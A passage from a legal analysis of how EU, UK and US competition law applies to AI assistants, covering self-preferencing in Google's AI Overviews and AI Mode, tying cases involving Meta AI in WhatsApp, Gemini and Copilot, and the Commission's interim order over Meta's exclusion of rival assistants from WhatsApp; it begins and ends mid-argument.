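An AI answer built on licensed data is more likely to fall under the ban. If an AI Overview answers a question about last night's football from the same data feed that fills Google's sports unit, the Commission's reasoning should still apply, because only the format has changed. Most AI answers will mix sources, however, and the Commission found only that the sports unit relied "predominantly" on licensed data. It would have to decide whether to measure that share for each answer or across the whole product. Payment alone should not make an answer a distinct service. If Google paid newspapers but still chose from the whole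 web, there would be no pre-selected pool, but an answer written mainly from the articles of a few paid partners might be a distinct service. This gives Google a reason to be cautious about licensing content, even though many publishers want it to do so.

The easiest case for the Commission would be an answer that lets the user compare offers or make a booking. For example, a user might ask for a hotel in Lisbon for two people under €150 and get four hotels with prices and a button to reserve. Users of the old lodging unit entered the same information through menus. If the Commission judges a unit by the task it performs, it should not matter that they now type a sentence instead. Live prices would probably come from business feeds, which would make the answer distinct on the second ground. Comparison sites offer a similar service, and a link to one of them inside the text would be less prominent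 than Google's own offers. An answer about which of two phones has the longer battery life is a less clear case, because it compares products but does not compare offers or start a purchase.

AI Mode is the most complicated, since a single conversation can include all of these. When it answers a factual question with links, it works much like a search engine. But people can also ask it to translate a letter or draft a complaint, and the Commission has already treated translation on the results page as a distinct service. Google would probably reply that AI Mode is now part of Search, but the Commission assessed the shopping and lodging units separately even though they were part of the same page.

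ChatGPT and Perplexity offer chat services similar to AI Mode, but Google ranks their websites as ordinary links. Users can go directly from an AI Overview into AI Mode, and rivals have no equivalent path. This advantage is much like the one Google gave its product results by giving them their own tab. The case against AI Mode therefore looks stronger than the case against a plain AI Overview. If the Commission agreed, Google could offer rival assistants beside AI Mode, or limit AI Mode in Europe to what a search engine does.

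### Google's new European results pages

Google said within hours of the decision that it would have to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from its European results. PPC Land (2026) pointed out that the Commission had ordered equal treatment but had not told Google to remove any feature. The competition lawyer Thomas Höppner had made the same objection to Google's earlier changes in 2025. He argued that Google had chosen to push hotels down the page to turn hotels against the booking sites and then blame the law.

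On 8 September Google introduced a new layout. *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, Foo's report for Reuters, describes one specialised search engine at the top and two others below it in less detail, followed by a carousel of hotels, airlines or restaurants without live prices. Google's algorithm still decides the order. Google called the change the largest reduction in quality in the search engine's 29-year history, and said that people who tested the layout were often dissatisfied and had to retype their queries.

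The Next Web's *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud* questions these claims because Google is evaluating a layout it designed and has not published its data or methods. One of Google's complaints has some outside support. Google says that its earlier DMA changes cut free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. Mirai, a hotel technology company that PPC Land cites, found that hotels in countries covered by the DMA had 30% fewer clicks and 36% fewer direct bookings than hotels elsewhere. These figures suggest that the way Google complied hurt hotels, but they cannot show that Google had no other way to comply with the law.

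Search Engine Roundtable (2026), a news site about search, points to an apparent inconsistency in how Google measures quality. When Google tested a similar change in 2024, it counted lost visits to hotel websites and additional searches as signs that the results had got worse. But the site argues that AI Overviews and AI Mode also send fewer people to websites and lead to more searches.

The deadline was 21 September, counted from the day of the decision. Five days later, a search for "things to do in Brussels" still showed Google's own carousel of travel advertisements first, as it had in August 2024. The Initiative for Neutral Search, a campaign group, published the comparison, and *Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported it. Januschewsky, who advises small businesses, thinks Google is keeping the advantages that earn it money and making a show of removing others so that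 it can blame the EU for worse results. One example is weak evidence for that, but in July the Commission was more positive about Google's changes to free results for shopping, hotels and flights, which it called substantial progress, than about the changes to shopping advertisements and sports, which it was still assessing.

Google said in July that it was considering an appeal against the search decision. An appeal would not suspend the order. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported that Google appealed in September against separate DMA orders on sharing search data and opening Android. Rivals are preparing compensation claims, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026). National courts may not contradict the Commission's finding while it stands, so these companies would mainly have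 to prove what the breach cost them.

### The British rule covers AI answers by name

Under the United Kingdom's own regime, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write rules for it, as long as they are proportionate. The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025, and on 17 June 2026 it imposed a fair-ranking requirement that takes effect on 17 December.

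The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* gives AI Overviews and AI Mode as examples of the features it covers. It applies to how Google ranks and presents unpaid results inside an AI answer, such as which websites an AI Overview links to and how visible the links are. It also applies to how Google ranks unpaid results relative to AI features, which should include its decision to put an AI Overview above the links. A British publisher therefore does not need to argue that an AI Overview is a separate service.

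Google must use objective criteria for all this, and apply the same criteria to its own products as to "equivalent" products from other companies. Google could still argue, as it could under Article 102, that a summary and a news article are not equivalent. It could also argue that it places everything on the page by usefulness, and that AI Overviews come first because users find them useful. Some respondents to the consultation wanted criteria that outsiders could verify, but the CMA thought the word "objective" was clear enough (*Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, 2026).

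Other parts of the requirement will be easier to enforce. Google must not consider whether a publisher buys advertising from it or has kept its content out of AI answers through controls that the CMA required separately. Google must give 30 business days' notice of a ranking change that publishers could prepare for. If at least 50 publishers give feedback on a significant change within 30 business days of its taking effect, Google must send the details to the CMA.

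Google asked for freedom to experiment with new features and with improvements to existing ones, and the CMA agreed only in part. For up to six months after launching a new feature in the UK, Google may depart from its duty to apply the same criteria to its own and other companies' products, but only as far as necessary to find out how useful the feature is. Improvements to an existing feature do not qualify unless the CMA approves. This limit matters for AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Google revises constantly but launched in the UK well over six months ago.

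British law is also more lenient than the DMA because, if the CMA investigates a breach, Google can argue that the benefits to users outweigh the harm to competition and that it could not have achieved them otherwise. The law firm Steptoe considers the fair-ranking requirement more orthodox than the CMA's rules on publishers' content. According to techhelp.ca's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*, the ranking requirement excludes paid results, and Google's designation does not cover the standalone Gemini assistant. The CMA has not yet imposed specific measures on specialised search services, the main subject of the EU decision, but may do so later.

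## Tying: when the assistant comes with the platform

*Tying* means supplying one product only together with a second, distinct product. An enforcer alleging tying has to show that people who wanted the platform had to take the assistant as well. It does not have to find a rival that the platform's owner treated worse than itself, which is hard to do for AI Overviews.

### The European test

The EU test took its present form in the dispute over Windows Media Player, a program for playing music and video that Microsoft built into Windows. The European Commission objected in 2004, and in *Microsoft v Commission* (2007) the General Court upheld its finding of abuse. An enforcer must establish four things:

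1. The two products are distinct.
2. The firm is dominant in the market for the first product.
3. Customers cannot get the first product without the second. Lawyers call this coercion.
4. The tie is capable of excluding competitors.

The firm can then try to prove an objective justification.

The latest ruling on tying is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) in *Google Android*. Google required phone makers that wanted its app store, the Play Store, to install the Google Search app from 2011 and the Chrome browser from August 2012. On 2 July 2026 the Court upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion for these and other restrictions. It held that tying is, in principle, a departure from competition on the merits, having said nearly the opposite about self-preferencing in *Google Shopping*. An enforcer who can prove a tie therefore starts from a stronger position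 than one who proves self-preferencing, but must still show that the tie can exclude rivals.

Google argued that the Commission should have asked whether its conditions could exclude a rival as efficient as Google. The Court replied that the Commission is not required to ask this, and that the question makes little sense in a market where network effects and other barriers may prevent such a rival from emerging. In *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) conclude that the judgment lowers the threshold for proving abuse in digital markets.

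### American law after Internet Explorer

American courts also begin by asking whether there are two products. In *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde* (1984), a hospital near New Orleans required surgical patients to use one firm of anaesthetists. An anaesthetist it had turned away sued. The hospital said it sold a single package, but the Supreme Court held that the answer depends on "the character of the demand for the two items", not on how closely they work together. Patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist, so there were two products. The hospital still won because 70% of the parish's patients went to other hospitals, and it lacked the power to force its package on them.

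When a seller does have that power, American courts ordinarily condemn tying without weighing its benefits. But the Supreme Court has pointed out that if a buyer would never have bought the second product from anyone, the tie has not taken a sale from a rival. ChatGPT has not lost a customer when someone who had no interest in assistants starts asking Meta AI for recipes after it appears in WhatsApp. That person might have started using ChatGPT later, but a plaintiff would need evidence of this.

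In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a case about the Internet Explorer browser in Windows, a federal appeals court made an exception for platform software. The court thought that the separate-demand test relies too much on past demand. When a firm first combines two products, customers have been getting them separately, so they count as two products under the test even if the combination is better. The court therefore required the *rule of reason*, under which a plaintiff must show that the harm to competition outweighs the benefits. It sent the tying claim back to the trial court, and the government dropped the claim.

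Microsoft still lost on monopolisation. It had left Internet Explorer out of the Windows tool for removing programs, and had mixed the browser's code with the operating system's so that deleting browser files could damage Windows. The court found no adequate justification for either step. Someone suing over a built-in assistant in the United States would benefit from looking for similar acts, which make an assistant harder to avoid without improving it.

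### When is an assistant a separate product?

EU courts have long accepted that two products can be distinct even if one is useless without the other. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, argued that its guns, cartridge strips and nails formed a single fastening system, but in 1991 the General Court found three separate markets. As Davies notes, independent firms made nails but not the guns or the strips. Other relevant factors are the technical features of the products, the history of their development and how the dominant firm sells them.

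Microsoft argued that nobody wanted an operating system without a media player. The General Court rejected this test because complementary products could never count as separate under it. Windows and the media player were separate products even though Microsoft had built one into the other, because people wanted players from other suppliers, such as RealNetworks, and Microsoft itself offered its player for Apple computers.

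On this approach, Meta AI is very probably distinct from WhatsApp. Davies points to ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Mistral's Le Chat. They do almost the same things as Meta AI, and many people pay for more powerful versions. Meta also launched a separate Meta AI app in April 2025, much as Microsoft had offered its player outside Windows. And WhatsApp had worked for more than a decade without an assistant.

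Meta could reply that demand for a paid assistant that writes code is weak evidence of demand for a button that answers questions in a group chat. It could also argue that messaging apps are changing. The General Court accepted in 2007 that products which start out separate may later become one, but it judged Microsoft's conduct by the market as it stood in May 1999, when the abuse began. The comparable date for Meta AI in Europe would be March 2025, when people plainly did get their assistants elsewhere. A case about an integration that begins in 2030 might be harder to win if assistants have become a standard part of messaging apps by then.

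AI Overviews are a harder case. If Davies is right that Google enters the news market when its summary satisfies the reader, Google is competing with publishers. But that does not quite show that an AI Overview is a second product, because demand for newspapers is not demand for a short summary at the top of a results page.

Perplexity's summaries offer a closer comparison, but people use Perplexity instead of a search engine. If the two are substitutes, an AI Overview looks more like a new way of doing what Google Search already did than like a media player added to Windows. Google also does not offer AI Overviews separately. But Search ran for more than 25 years without them, and Davies mentions a small search engine, Kagi, that writes a summary only when the user ends a query with a question mark. These examples show that search and summaries can be separated, but not that users think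 of them as two products.

AI Mode has its own entry point and is conversational like ChatGPT, so it would be easier to treat as a distinct product. A finding that it is a "distinct service" under the DMA would support that view but would not settle it, because the test in tying law depends mainly on demand.

### What coercion means when the second product is free

Meta AI is free and WhatsApp users can ignore its blue circle, but that does not rule out coercion. Microsoft argued that users paid nothing extra for its media player and could install another. The General Court answered that a tie does not have to make anyone use the second product or stop them from using a competitor's. It was enough that customers could not get Windows without the player.

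The European Commission relied on this reasoning in *Facebook Marketplace*. In November 2024 it fined Meta €797.72 million (Digital Policy Alert, *European Union*) for tying Marketplace, a classified-ads service inside Facebook, to the social network and for imposing unfair terms on rivals that advertised on the network. On tying, Meta answered that users can choose whether to engage with Marketplace "and many don't" (City AM, *EU fines Meta £660m for competition rule breaches over Facebook Marketplace*).

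According to Davies, the Commission accepted that users could make Marketplace less visible but found that they could not remove it. Marketplace was on by default, the settings were "limited and complex", and few people had much reason to spend time changing them. The Commission also relied on Marketplace's ability to send Facebook notifications and appear in the News Feed and menus, which rival services could not do. This last point seems better evidence that Marketplace had an advantage than that anyone had to accept it.

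The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Facebook Marketplace* welcomes the decision and describes the conduct as "on-platform tying", in which a platform links services that share one interface. It argues that free products make tying more likely, because a platform that cannot attract people with a lower price has to add to what it offers, and it can move its existing users to the new service without building a new audience.

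Meta AI fits this idea of coercion better than Marketplace did, because WhatsApp users had no setting to turn it off when Davies wrote in August 2025. Google users could avoid an AI Overview by adding "-ai" to a query, but had to do so every time. Davies thinks this could still amount to coercion, since few people will bother. Google could fairly reply that typing three characters is neither limited nor complex in the way Facebook's settings were. Google also has a "Web" filter that shows only links, though users must select it for each search too.

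If the lack of a permanent off switch is enough to show coercion, the coercion condition will exclude very little. WhatsApp's voice calls would meet it too, because users cannot remove them. A tying case would then depend almost entirely on whether the second product is distinct and whether the tie can exclude rivals.

*Google Android* also weakens the argument that people can simply download something else. Rival search apps and browsers were free and easy to install, but the General Court found that in practice people did not install them, or did so on too few devices. Google said this was because its own apps were better. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that once the Commission had proved that pre-installation distorted users' choices, Google had to prove that those choices reflected quality. So if an authority can show a similar bias for a built-in assistant, uncertainty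 about why the assistant is popular will count against the platform's owner.

### Facebook Marketplace: the evidence and the critics

The Commission's evidence that Marketplace's rivals could suffer was mainly about distribution. *AT.40684* (2026), a set of slides on the decision, outlines the argument. Facebook was ubiquitous, it showed users the Marketplace tab and notifications on a large scale, and it supplied much of Marketplace's traffic. A classified-ads service needs many visitors quickly because buyers attract sellers and most people use only one such service. Marketplace got these visitors at no cost, while its rivals had to invest heavily to find theirs.

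The Commission then asked whether rivals could make up the difference by advertising. It compared the reach and cost of advertisements on Facebook and elsewhere with the traffic that the tie brought in, and concluded that rivals could not. Although it did not have to prove actual effects, it also tracked how many visitors and sellers Marketplace had relative to its two largest rivals, and found the trend consistent with a tie that could restrict competition.

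Jain and Shah (2025), in *50 Shades of Tying*, think the Commission did too little to weigh the tie's benefits. They say the tie brought 800 million users to online classified ads, more than all of Marketplace's competitors had combined, and that the Commission never answered this point. But the figure supports the Commission's case as much as Meta's, because while those users may have gained a convenient service, their number also shows how large an audience Facebook could give Marketplace. Jain and Shah consider the Commission's finding on unfair terms better founded.

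Dirk Auer, a competition-policy specialist at the International Center for Law and Economics, objects in Reason that "rivals have thrived" while Marketplace has remained a secondary player. Meta similarly accuses the Commission of protecting established businesses from innovation in *Our Response to the European Commission's Decision on Facebook Marketplace* (2024). Rivals' success is not a complete defence, because EU law requires only that the conduct be capable of excluding them. But if they were still doing well seven years after Marketplace became available in Europe in 2017, the Commission's argument that they could not offset its advantage deserves some doubt.

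Meta appealed to the General Court. MLex's *Meta's appeal over Facebook Marketplace fine published by EU court* (2025) lists seven grounds, which cover the legal analysis, the market definition, the fine and the remedies. The appeal appears to be still pending. In June 2026 the General Court annulled a separate decision that had designated Meta as a gatekeeper for Marketplace under the DMA (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), but the tying fine was not at issue. The General Court's ruling on coercion will matter for Meta AI too, since the argument about WhatsApp draws heavily on this case.

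### Italy's case on Meta AI in WhatsApp

The Italian Competition Authority has already applied a tying theory to an assistant. It opened case A576 on 22 July 2025, inspected the premises of Meta's Italian subsidiary on 29 July and announced the case the next day. In its press release, *A576* (2025), the authority objected that Meta had combined Meta AI with WhatsApp without any request from users and had placed it prominently on the screen and in the search bar. It suspected that Meta was moving WhatsApp's customers into the new market for assistants by "imposing" two distinct services on them.

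The authority also explained how Meta might keep these users. Meta AI draws on information that people give it over time, so its answers may become more useful, and someone who switched to another assistant would have to start again. This is plausible, but it applies to any assistant with a memory, and the authority would need to show that it affects whether people switch.

Proving that the tie can exclude rivals will probably be harder than it was for Marketplace. People go to a classified-ads site because other people are there, but an assistant does not become more useful when more people use it, except through the data its owner collects. People can also easily use more than one assistant. An authority would have to base its case on that data, the assistant's memory of its users, and users' habits. Meta AI reached American WhatsApp users before Europeans, and this staggered launch could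 provide evidence. If use of rival assistants grew more slowly in each country once Meta AI appeared in WhatsApp there, that would be much better evidence than the size of WhatsApp's user base.

In the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*, Davies calls the original integration "a fairly clear cut abuse of dominance case", but in his longer paper he writes that it is hard to say, without a closer look at the market, whether the integration could exclude anyone. The paper cites a 25% fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a forum for programming questions, after the launch of ChatGPT as evidence that general-purpose AI can draw users away from specialised services. But ChatGPT was not tied to a dominant platform, so the fall shows how attractive an assistant can be, not what effect tying one would have.

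Davies also uses Stack Overflow to suggest a theory of harm that he admits is novel, which he calls "foreclosure by enclosure". Questions and answers on the forum are public, and any company can train a model on them. If people ask a built-in assistant instead, only its owner sees the exchange. A dominant platform could therefore deprive rivals of training data without refusing them anything. Applying the theory to WhatsApp would also require evidence that people used to ask in public what they now ask Meta AI, and many of those questions, such as how to plan a group trip, were probably never on a forum.

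In November 2025 the Italian Competition Authority widened the case to cover new Meta AI features in WhatsApp and contract terms that shut out rival assistants. According to DLA Piper (2025), the authority feared serious and irreparable harm, partly because consumers are reluctant to change their habits. Davies reports that the authority also considered stopping Meta from making Meta AI more prominent during the investigation. In December it announced an interim order requiring Meta to suspend the exclusionary terms. The order helps rival assistants return to WhatsApp but does not let users remove Meta AI, so the original complaint remains. Particle.news' *Italian Antitrust Authority Launches Investigation Into Meta’s WhatsApp AI* gives 31 December 2026 as the planned end of the investigation.

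### Gemini and the phone makers

A tying case about Gemini would most naturally concern phone makers, as *Google Android* did. Gemini has its own website and iPhone app, and Android owners also install ChatGPT, which is good evidence that the assistant is a separate product. Google can answer that phones have come with voice assistants since 2011 and that Gemini is only the successor to one. That is a better argument than Meta has for WhatsApp, though modern assistants do far more than the early ones did.

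An enforcer should have little trouble proving dominance. The Commission found Google dominant in Android app stores outside China, and its tying findings have survived both appeals. But to establish coercion, an enforcer would have to look at Google's current contracts. Google says it adapted its agreements in 2018 to comply with the Commission's decision, according to Claims Journal's *Google Loses EU Top Court Fight Over $4.7 Billion Android Fine* (2026). It then began to offer European phone makers a paid licence for the Play Store that did not require Search or Chrome. The enforcer would need to find out whether any phone maker must now install Gemini, or give it the assistant button, to get the Play Store or something else it cannot do without.

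In the United States, Judge Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 not to make a Play Store licence conditional on distributing Gemini. If phone makers choose Gemini because Google pays them to, there is no tie in the ordinary sense, and the law on exclusive distribution fits better. Coercion would be easier to prove for functions that Google builds into Android itself and that phone makers cannot remove.

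### Copilot: antitrust and consumer claims

In 2020 Slack, a workplace messaging company, complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was bundling its rival product, Teams, with Office. The Commission opened a tying investigation, and in September 2025 it accepted binding commitments from Microsoft, including an offer of its office suites without Teams at a lower price. The Commission therefore never reached a final decision on whether Microsoft had broken the law.

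The same theory could apply to Copilot in Word, Excel and the other office programs. Microsoft's pricing suggests that Copilot and the office suite are separate products. When it launched Copilot for business customers in November 2023, it charged $30 per user per month on top of the subscription. But the separate charge meant that a business could buy the suite without Copilot, which defeats a claim of coercion. That would change if Microsoft stopped selling the suite without Copilot, or priced the two so that buying the suite alone made no sense.

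Home subscribers' options were less obvious. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces both competition and consumer law, sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million of them. Microsoft had added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans and raised the prices. The annual Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159. According to the regulator, Microsoft told subscribers to accept the new plan or cancel, and only those who began to cancel learned that they could keep their old features at the old price in a "Classic" plan. Microsoft apologised in November and offered refunds to those who switched to Classic.

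That lawsuit is a consumer-law case, so it depends on what Microsoft told its customers. The regulator does not have to prove that Microsoft is dominant, that Copilot is a separate product or that any rival lost business, so even a complete win would not establish tying. The facts could still help an antitrust authority. Microsoft would argue that the Classic plan let people have Word without Copilot, and the authority could answer that a hidden option is no better than the complicated settings in *Facebook Marketplace*.

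American antitrust officials may take a wider view. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft covering software licensing, cloud computing and AI products, though an investigation is not a finding about Copilot. A tying claim about Copilot in Windows also faces a practical difficulty because users can uninstall the app, which they could not do with Internet Explorer in the 1990s.

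### The four conditions applied

| Built-in AI | Two distinct products? | Dominance in the first? | Coercion? | Capable of excluding rivals? | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Very probably: people use and pay for separate assistants | Likely: the Commission has reached this view provisionally | Likely: no off switch when Italy opened its case | Uncertain: the largest rivals find most users elsewhere | Capability to exclude |
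| AI Overviews in Google Search | Doubtful: a summary may just be a new form of search | Yes, on past findings | Arguable: users can avoid them only one search at a time | Plausible for publishers that depend on Google | Distinct products |
| Gemini on Android | Probably, though phones have long included assistants | Yes, for Android app stores | Depends on current contracts with phone makers | Plausible if rivals cannot match its place on the phone | Coercion |
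| Copilot in Windows and Microsoft 365 | Probably: Microsoft has sold it to businesses separately | Plausible, but needs proof for each market | Weak where users can remove it or buy a plan without it | Uncertain: little public evidence on rivals' losses | Coercion |

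## Refusing or limiting rival assistants' access

*Refusal to supply* means that a dominant firm denies rivals something it controls, or offers it only on terms they cannot use. Such claims were long very hard to win under EU law because courts did not want to take away a firm's reward for building things. In February 2025 the Court of Justice relaxed the test for platforms developed with outside users in mind. Eight months later Meta barred rival assistants from WhatsApp, and the European Commission relied on the relaxed test for the first time in the resulting case.

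### From newspaper delivery to car dashboards

The strict test comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published Der Standard, an Austrian daily with 3.6% of national newspaper circulation. A much larger publisher, Mediaprint, ran the country's only nationwide service for delivering papers to homes in the early morning, and Bronner wanted it to carry Der Standard for a reasonable fee. The Court of Justice held that Mediaprint's refusal could be an abuse only under these conditions:

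1. The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that wants access.
2. The dominant firm has no objective justification.
3. Access is indispensable, meaning that no actual or potential substitute exists.

Der Standard could still reach readers by post and through shops and kiosks. The paper was too small to afford its own delivery network, but this did not help Bronner. He would have had to show that a second network made no economic sense even for a publisher as large as Mediaprint. OpenAI could hardly meet this test against WhatsApp, because OpenAI has its own website and app.

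The Court has since held that *Bronner*'s strict test does not apply in several situations. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) lists them. They include cases where a firm grants access on unfair terms, or controls publicly funded infrastructure that it does not own. *Android Auto* (2025) added a further exception, which matters most for AI assistants.

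Android Auto is Google's software for using phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018, Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, asked Google to make JuicePass, its app for finding and booking charging points, work on Android Auto. Google declined, saying at first that only media and messaging apps could connect, and later citing security and the need to ration its engineers' time. The Italian competition authority fined Google about €102 million.

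The Court of Justice held that *Bronner* protects a facility that a firm developed for its own business. If the firm built it "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it", a refusal can be abusive even if the applicant could manage without access. In this case, it was enough that access to Android Auto would make JuicePass more attractive to drivers. An authority must still show that the refusal can harm competition, and the platform's owner can refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. If the only obstacle is that the necessary software doesn't exist, the owner must write it within a reasonable time and may ask for an appropriate payment.

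The boundary between the two tests is unsettled. Schrepel cites a pending case about a Bulgarian gas pipeline, in which an adviser to the Court argued in April 2026 that *Bronner* could still apply to infrastructure built with public funds.

### Meta's ban and the fee that replaced it

AI companies reached WhatsApp users through the WhatsApp for Business API, the interface that a shop or airline uses to connect its systems to the app. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. According to Schrepel, Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for these assistants' replies to users' questions.

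On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp, except its own Meta AI. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. Zapia, one of the excluded assistants, stopped operating there on 15 January and compared the policy to a phone manufacturer deciding which apps its customers may install. Other providers complained to the European Commission and many national authorities, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*.

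Italy acted first because its authority was already investigating Meta's placement of Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* points out that the authority described the API in words taken almost directly from *Android Auto*. Davies, in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, had expected this because Meta had plainly built the API for other companies to use. The authority cited two reasons for urgency: the "unrepeatable" opportunities to train AI models at this stage and Meta's exclusive access to an enormous user base. Its interim order of December 2025 protected rivals' access to Italy's 37 million WhatsApp users.

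The European Commission opened its own case, AT.41034, on 4 December 2025. According to PPC Land, the Commission initially left Italy out to avoid duplicating the national order. It extended the case to Italy in April 2026. European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach* reports that the Commission's investigation absorbed the Italian one on the same subject.

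Meta made two concessions. The Commission sent it formal objections on 9 February 2026, and on 4 March Meta dropped the ban but introduced a charge for each message a rival assistant sent. The price varied with the country of the person receiving the message, from €0.0490 to €0.1323. At those rates, a person who gets ten replies a day would cost a rival €14.70 to €39.69 over 30 days. Few makers of a free assistant could recover that from advertising or from the minority of users who pay. The same fee would not deter Meta from offering Meta AI, because Meta would be paying itself.

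In April the Commission sent supplementary objections, saying the fee seemed to exclude rivals just as the ban had. Meta then offered a month of free access from 13 May while the two sides discussed commitments. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms in force before 15 October 2025, within five working days and for up to three years.

### How the Commission reasoned

*Interim measures* are binding orders that apply during an investigation. To impose them, the Commission needs to find an infringement only "at first sight", but it must also show an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It published the full text of the WhatsApp decision on 20 October 2026.

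Steptoe explains that, in the Commission's view, WhatsApp's large user base and network effects make it an important point of access for companies that want to offer digital services to Europeans. The same factors supported the Commission's finding of dominance. Meta's control of a route to the people who use AI assistants was enough, so the Commission did not have to find that Meta was strong in assistants.

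The most original part of the decision is its treatment of the access that Meta had already given. When dominant firms cut off existing customers in earlier cases, the Commission and courts treated the previous supply as one fact to weigh under the law on refusals. In a case about spare parts for watches, the Commission held that previous supply was not enough on its own. It matters more in the WhatsApp decision, where it helps to decide whether *Bronner* is relevant at all. The Commission reasoned that Meta had designed the API for outside companies and had then given them access. It therefore did not use *Bronner*'s strict test, and wrote that "access does not need to be indispensable". Instead, it asked whether Meta had departed from competition on the merits in a way capable of excluding rivals. Schrepel analysed 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites *Android Auto*.

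The European Commission notes that before October 2025 Meta's API terms contained no limitation on general-purpose assistants, and that Meta had let several of them operate for months or years. This is the best answer if Meta objects that it built the API so that businesses could talk to their customers and never meant it as a way to distribute chatbots.

Dominant firms usually argue that a duty to share discourages investment. The Commission answered that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access", and that it could no longer rely on this argument after voluntarily opening such a platform. This answer is persuasive for money Meta spent before 2022, but less so for future investment. A company designing a new interface today may conclude from the decision that it is safer to keep rivals out from the start than to admit them and risk being unable to exclude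 them later.

The Commission treated the fee as equivalent to a refusal. Ribera said it was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors", but the decision does not settle what Meta could lawfully charge. Schrepel finds no precedent for a price of zero in a Commission order under Article 102, and *Android Auto* seems to entitle a platform's owner to some payment. Zero is practical for an interim order, though, because Meta chose that price itself and the Commission did not have to calculate a fair one before it knew the costs. If carrying the messages proves expensive, three years of free access would burden Meta substantially, and the Commission would need a better answer on price in its final decision.

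The Commission was concerned that smaller firms might leave the market before a final decision, making the harm irreparable. Ribera warned that the market could "have tipped" by then, as other digital markets had. Small firms and newcomers can still challenge the large companies in this market, and an assistant that gains users early also gains data with which to improve. A 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom helps the Commission because it established that harm can be urgent even when it builds up gradually.

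The evidence on tipping is mixed. ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell by 20 percentage points in the first half of 2026, so early leaders can lose share quickly. But the main beneficiary was Gemini, which belongs to another large platform owner, and the figures offer little evidence on whether a firm like Luzia could recover after losing its main route to users. The case for urgency is much stronger for small assistants that started on WhatsApp than for OpenAI.

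### Meta's objections

Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp because they had other ways to reach people. The Commission rejected this, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The argument would probably have won the case under *Bronner*, but it is no longer decisive under *Android Auto*. It still matters to whether the ban could exclude anyone, and it will probably be Meta's best point in the main investigation. The Commission would probably respond by citing start-ups such as Luzia, which may have few other ways to find users.

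Meta also blamed technical pressure. *AI bots can't use WhatsApp anymore*, by the messaging-software company ProcessOne, quotes Meta's complaint that the bots were a "burden on its systems and support teams". A chatbot may well send far more messages than a shop confirming an order, but a limit on volume or a charge that reflects the cost would deal with the load without excluding a whole category of rivals. The March fee suggests that Meta could carry the traffic if someone paid for it. The Commission rejected this justification too. Ribera stressed that Meta only had to return to what it had been doing until January, which required no new engineering.

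Meta objected more bluntly after the order. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), it said the Commission had decided that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" could use a paid product for free, and that the European businesses that pay were subsidising them. Meta is right that the order does not distinguish between OpenAI and a start-up, but its claim of a subsidy is weaker. Under the old terms, an assistant's replies were free because they counted as service messages, the category for answers to people who have written first, such as a hotel's reply to a guest's question. Businesses paid for other kinds of message, such as advertising. The order therefore restores a general rule that had also benefited assistants, though Meta may never have expected anyone to use it so heavily.

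Ribera denied that the order was meant to protect European firms, and said that half of the complainants were American AI companies.

### The appeal and the final decision

Meta said it would challenge the order in the General Court, and it has one encouraging precedent. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to license to its rivals the map of German sales areas it used to organise the data. Steptoe recalls that the EU courts suspended the order within months because the legal assessment was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order. Meta can make both arguments too, since the Commission is applying a new rule and the harm the Commission fears has not yet happened.

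When Steptoe wrote about the order, the five-day deadline had passed, but there was no public confirmation that Meta had restored access. The obligation took effect before any appeal, and if Meta does not comply, it risks daily penalties and a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover.

To win the main case, the Commission will have to prove the infringement to the full standard. Steptoe, writing before the full text was available, expected the decisive question to be whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants. The Commission now plainly considers this the wrong question. If the EU courts disagreed and returned to the indispensability test in *Bronner*, the Commission's case would be seriously weakened.

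### Opening Android to rival assistants

The DMA did not help in the WhatsApp case, because its duty to open messaging apps benefits other messaging services and does not mention AI assistants. Its rule for operating systems is more suitable. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies effective access, free of charge, to the operating system features that its own services use. It therefore settles whether a gatekeeper must give access and what it may charge, the two questions that make AT.41034 difficult.

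On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must do under this rule for AI assistants. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, the Commission found that rival assistants have restricted access to key Android functions and that Gemini "is uniquely placed to become the leading AI offering on mobile devices". It ordered Google to give competing assistants equal access.

Several of Gemini's abilities show why access to the operating system matters:

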